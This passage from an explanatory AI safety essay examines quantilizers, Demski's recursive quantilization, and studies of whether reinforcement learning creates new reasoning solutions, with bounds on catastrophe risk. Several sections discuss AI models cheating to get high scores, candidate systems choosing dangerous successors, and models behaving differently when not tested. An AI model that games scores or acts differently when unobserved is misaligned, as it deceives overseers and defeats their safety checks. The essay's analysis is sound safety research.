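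But if it carried out all those attempts, it would also cause their hidden harm. A cure takes 1/p attempts on average, so the expected harm is k/p, where k is the expected harm of one attempt. This equals the worst case for a quantilizer with q = p, but repeated trial and error causes this much expected harm however the harm is distributed among possible attempts. The system could avoid the harm of the failed attempts by only writing plans and carrying out the best one, but then it would be quantilizing again.

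Speed and quality may not be so separate. A person with a thousand years to think might have ideas that nobody has in a normal lifetime. Those ideas would come from a situation no human has been in, so the record of human behavior would again provide little evidence about their safety.

### Quantilizers that improve other quantilizers

Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed *recursive quantilization*, which uses quantilizers to improve the inputs of other quantilizers. People can't perfectly specify the score, the trusted distribution or q. If a system learns the score instead, people still have to specify how it should learn, and if a second system learns how the first should learn, that system needs its own specification. Recursive quantilization tries to learn at all these levels at once.

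In the first version, from *Learning Normativity* (2020), every candidate system supplies an answer to the original task, a score for judging other candidates, a trusted distribution and a value of q. The procedure draws three candidates at random. It takes the score from one, the distribution from another and q from the third, then quantilizes to produce a new candidate. It repeats this until the distribution of candidates stops changing.

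Demski noticed that harmful candidates in the starting distribution could choose innocent-looking but dangerous successors and then disappear. Someone who inspected the final candidates could not penalize the original ones that chose them.

*Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020) revises the design so that the candidates are systems that answer questions. People supply the first trusted distribution and the first score. In each later round, two systems drawn from the previous round supply these instead, one giving the score and the other the trusted distribution, and both are used to quantilize. A model then learns to imitate the result, as in Christiano's amplification. Amplification has a person make the decisions at every stage, which may limit how capable the system becomes, while Demski's design lets the system improve on human reasoning by using what people have taught it about good reasoning.

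Demski also explains that quantilizers may be poorly suited to repeated improvement, because each round can divide the catastrophe bound by q again. If the first distribution has a catastrophe rate of one in a billion and q is 0.1, the bound reaches 1 after nine rounds and no longer guarantees anything.

A possible remedy is for each round to get better at detecting catastrophes, so that later rounds add less risk. If the first round adds a 0.1% risk and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total never exceeds 0.2%. If every round adds 0.1%, the chance of a catastrophe reaches 63% after 1,000 rounds. Demski suggests requiring each new system to have a much lower risk than the last, perhaps half, and stopping when the procedure can't find one. But the earlier systems estimate that risk, so a single bad estimate could make the whole chain unsafe. Demski had no argument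 that the improvement would be large enough.

Random choice is also more dangerous here than in an ordinary quantilizer. One badly chosen score can lead to a bad system, which supplies a bad score or distribution to the next round. After ten further rounds, a system depends on 1,024 draws from the first round. If one draw in 1,000 is bad enough to spoil everything that depends on it, the final system has a 64% chance of being spoiled.

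Another difficulty, similar to the cancer project's, is that only a few of the many possible systems with consistent values have the values people want. Demski concludes that the probability of catastrophe in the starting distribution would be higher than the fraction q needed to find a good system. This means h is greater than p, so the bound is vacuous from the first round.

Demski proposes searching only among systems similar to one that already works. The search is then safe if catastrophic changes are rare among small changes, even if safe systems are rare among all possible systems. This is a more reasonable assumption, but it needs a good measure of similarity, because a system could answer almost every question as the original does and differ only in preferring a successor with the opposite values.

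One commenter on the post doubted that a method has to work at every level of capability. The commenter preferred an AI that returns to a safe default in any situation not on an approved list, which would grow over time. This would limit what the AI can do, but each addition to the list could be based on evidence from the AI's use.

### Does training find new solutions or only make old ones likelier?

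Language model developers already improve models in rounds. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the correct attempts more likely. If training only raises the probability of solutions the original model could already produce, that model is still a meaningful base distribution, and the s/p lower bound applies. If training creates new solutions, the original model's safety record provides little evidence that they are safe.

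Researchers compare models by *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over many problems. For a problem that a model solves with probability s per attempt, this chance is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. A model that solves the same problems more reliably, but no new ones, should have a higher pass@1 but about the same pass@k when k is large.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in math, coding and visual reasoning. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. On one math test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead at k = 128. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school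 problems the base model could solve, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems. *Distillation*, which trains a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, did expand the range of problems a model could solve.

One reply was that the training had been too short. The paper on ProRL, a method for training much longer, reported new solutions on some difficult tasks and no further progress on others, according to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026). *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested ProRL's models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. The second version solved 48 questions that its base model never did, but failed on 175 that the base model had solved at least once. Both solved another 2,388.

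In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained two small models and tested them on 120 problems from AIME, a US high school math competition. The first two rows below show their results, and the last two show results from Wu and colleagues.

| Task | One attempt, base model | One attempt, trained model | Many attempts, base model | Many attempts, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
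| AIME, 4 billion parameters | 10.3% | 19.8% | 61.6% (k = 256) | 61.4% |
| AIME, 8 billion parameters | 19.8% | 28.3% | 68.3% (k = 256) | 66.8% |
| Coloring graphs | 12% | 96% | 100% (k = 2,048) | 100% |
| Counting legs | 4% | 28% | 40% (k = 1,024) | 30% |

On average, the training made AIME solutions less than twice as likely. A quantilizer with q a little above 0.5 could match that increase on a problem the base model solves 10% of the time. But the whole text of an answer can change far more than its chance of being correct. Zhang and colleagues also built a hybrid that writes with the 4-billion-parameter base model but uses the trained model's first choice for the next token wherever the two models' first choices differ. These substitutions affected only about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement at one attempt. With 256 attempts, the hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems,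 more than the trained model.

The hybrid's answers averaged 6,217 tokens, about 249 of which came from the trained model. At each of those positions, a different token was most likely under the base model, so the trained model's token had a base probability of at most one half. An answer with 249 replacements is therefore at least 2²⁴⁹, or about 10⁷⁵, times as likely under the hybrid as under the base model. A bound like the quantilizer's is useless at that size if each exact text counts as a separate action. But in the successful answers to problems the base model had failed, about three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording. A useful bound would have to count texts with the same effects as one action, as in the earlier calculation with side effects.

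Ordinary training has the same problem with ties as the quantilizer. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that if every attempt at a problem fails, all the attempts get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them under the common training method. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, all eight attempts in a group of eight will fail 99.9992% of the time.

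One remedy is to have a teacher supply worked solutions to a few problems at the edge of the model's ability, and then return to reinforcement learning. Each of three rounds used 20 such problems. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. This is good evidence that a model can learn to solve new problems. But the worked solutions came from outside the base distribution, so safety also depends on the teacher. In the foundation's case, nobody has a cure that could serve as a worked solution.

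In a more controlled experiment, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (*Select and Improve*, 2026) taught a small model one or both of two methods for solving arithmetic puzzles with relabeled numbers, each suited to one type of puzzle. They then used reinforcement learning on harder puzzles. Models taught only one method stopped improving at about 50% or 60% accuracy, while those taught both learned which to use and reached at least 95%. Reinforcement learning also made the models better at using the methods they had been taught, but no new method appeared.

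Other results more strongly suggest that reinforcement learning can produce new solutions. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that applying reinforcement learning directly to a partly trained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the model was first trained on correct solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning only made its existing solutions more reliable. In *KARL* (2026), a model trained to search for information did better with two attempts than its base model did with 16. The paper presents this as evidence of new abilities, but making the same rare successes eight times as likely would have nearly the same effect, so a comparison at 16 attempts can't distinguish the two explanations.

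*SAGE* (2026), by contrast, proves that under the usual KL penalty, a correct answer can have a non-negligible probability after training only if it had a non-negligible probability before, although guided exploration can get around this limit. How restrictive the limit is depends largely on what counts as negligible. In the earlier calculation, a weak enough KL penalty raised the probability of a cure from one in a million to one half.

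Ordinary reinforcement learning seems mostly to make existing solutions more likely, with some exceptions. But these tests provide little evidence about the rarest solutions. If a model solves a problem about once in a million attempts, 16,384 attempts have only a 1.6% chance of including a success. If training then raised the success rate to 1%, the solution would look entirely new, even though the model could already produce it.

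In either case, the foundation would have to test the trained model, because the multiplier relative to the original model is enormous if the solution was very rare before training and has no limit if the solution was absent.

### Using a current AI model as the base distribution

Current models solve problems that people had failed to solve, so a model's solution rate on such problems can be far higher than any person's. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 solves it reliably, and its multiplier relative to the model is only 10.

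That multiplier applies to the model's own rate of harm, which may not be negligible. Suppose developers test four AI models and count the runs in which each one cheats. The rates in the table are illustrative. If a run with cheating has a hidden cost of 1 and any other run has a cost of 0, the chance of cheating is at most the measured rate divided by q.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Bound at q = 0.5 | Bound at q = 0.1 | Bound is vacuous at or below |
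|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.8% | 1.6% | 8% | q = 0.008 |
| Model B | 4% | 8% | 40% | q = 0.04 |
| Model C | 8% | 16% | 80% | q = 0.08 |
| Model D | 50% | Vacuous | Vacuous | q = 0.5 |

Even for the most honest model in the table, the bound becomes vacuous before selection reaches 7 bits. A problem that this model solves once in 1,000 attempts would need about 10 bits.

The risk of cheating may be close to this worst case, because cheating is often a way to get a high score. Suppose Model A solves a task honestly 1% of the time and gets an equally high score by cheating 0.8% of the time. At q = 0.018, a quantilizer keeps exactly these attempts and cheats 44% of the time. Splitting the task into parts may not help either. If each of the 156 answers in the earlier tree independently had a 0.8% chance of involving cheating, there would be a 71% chance that at least one did.

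However, most cheating does limited damage, and a model that cheats in 0.8% of runs may cause catastrophes a million times less often, or never. Calculating the bound for catastrophes requires the catastrophe rate, which can't be determined from the cheating rate. Developers would also measure cheating in particular test scenarios, and the rate during cancer research could be higher or lower.

The foundation could try to measure the model's catastrophe rate directly. If the model finds a cure in one attempt out of ten, limiting the worst-case chance of catastrophe to 1% requires a catastrophe rate below one in 1,000. Confirming that rate takes only about 3,000 attempts without a catastrophe. This is feasible for plans that experts can judge, provided the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.
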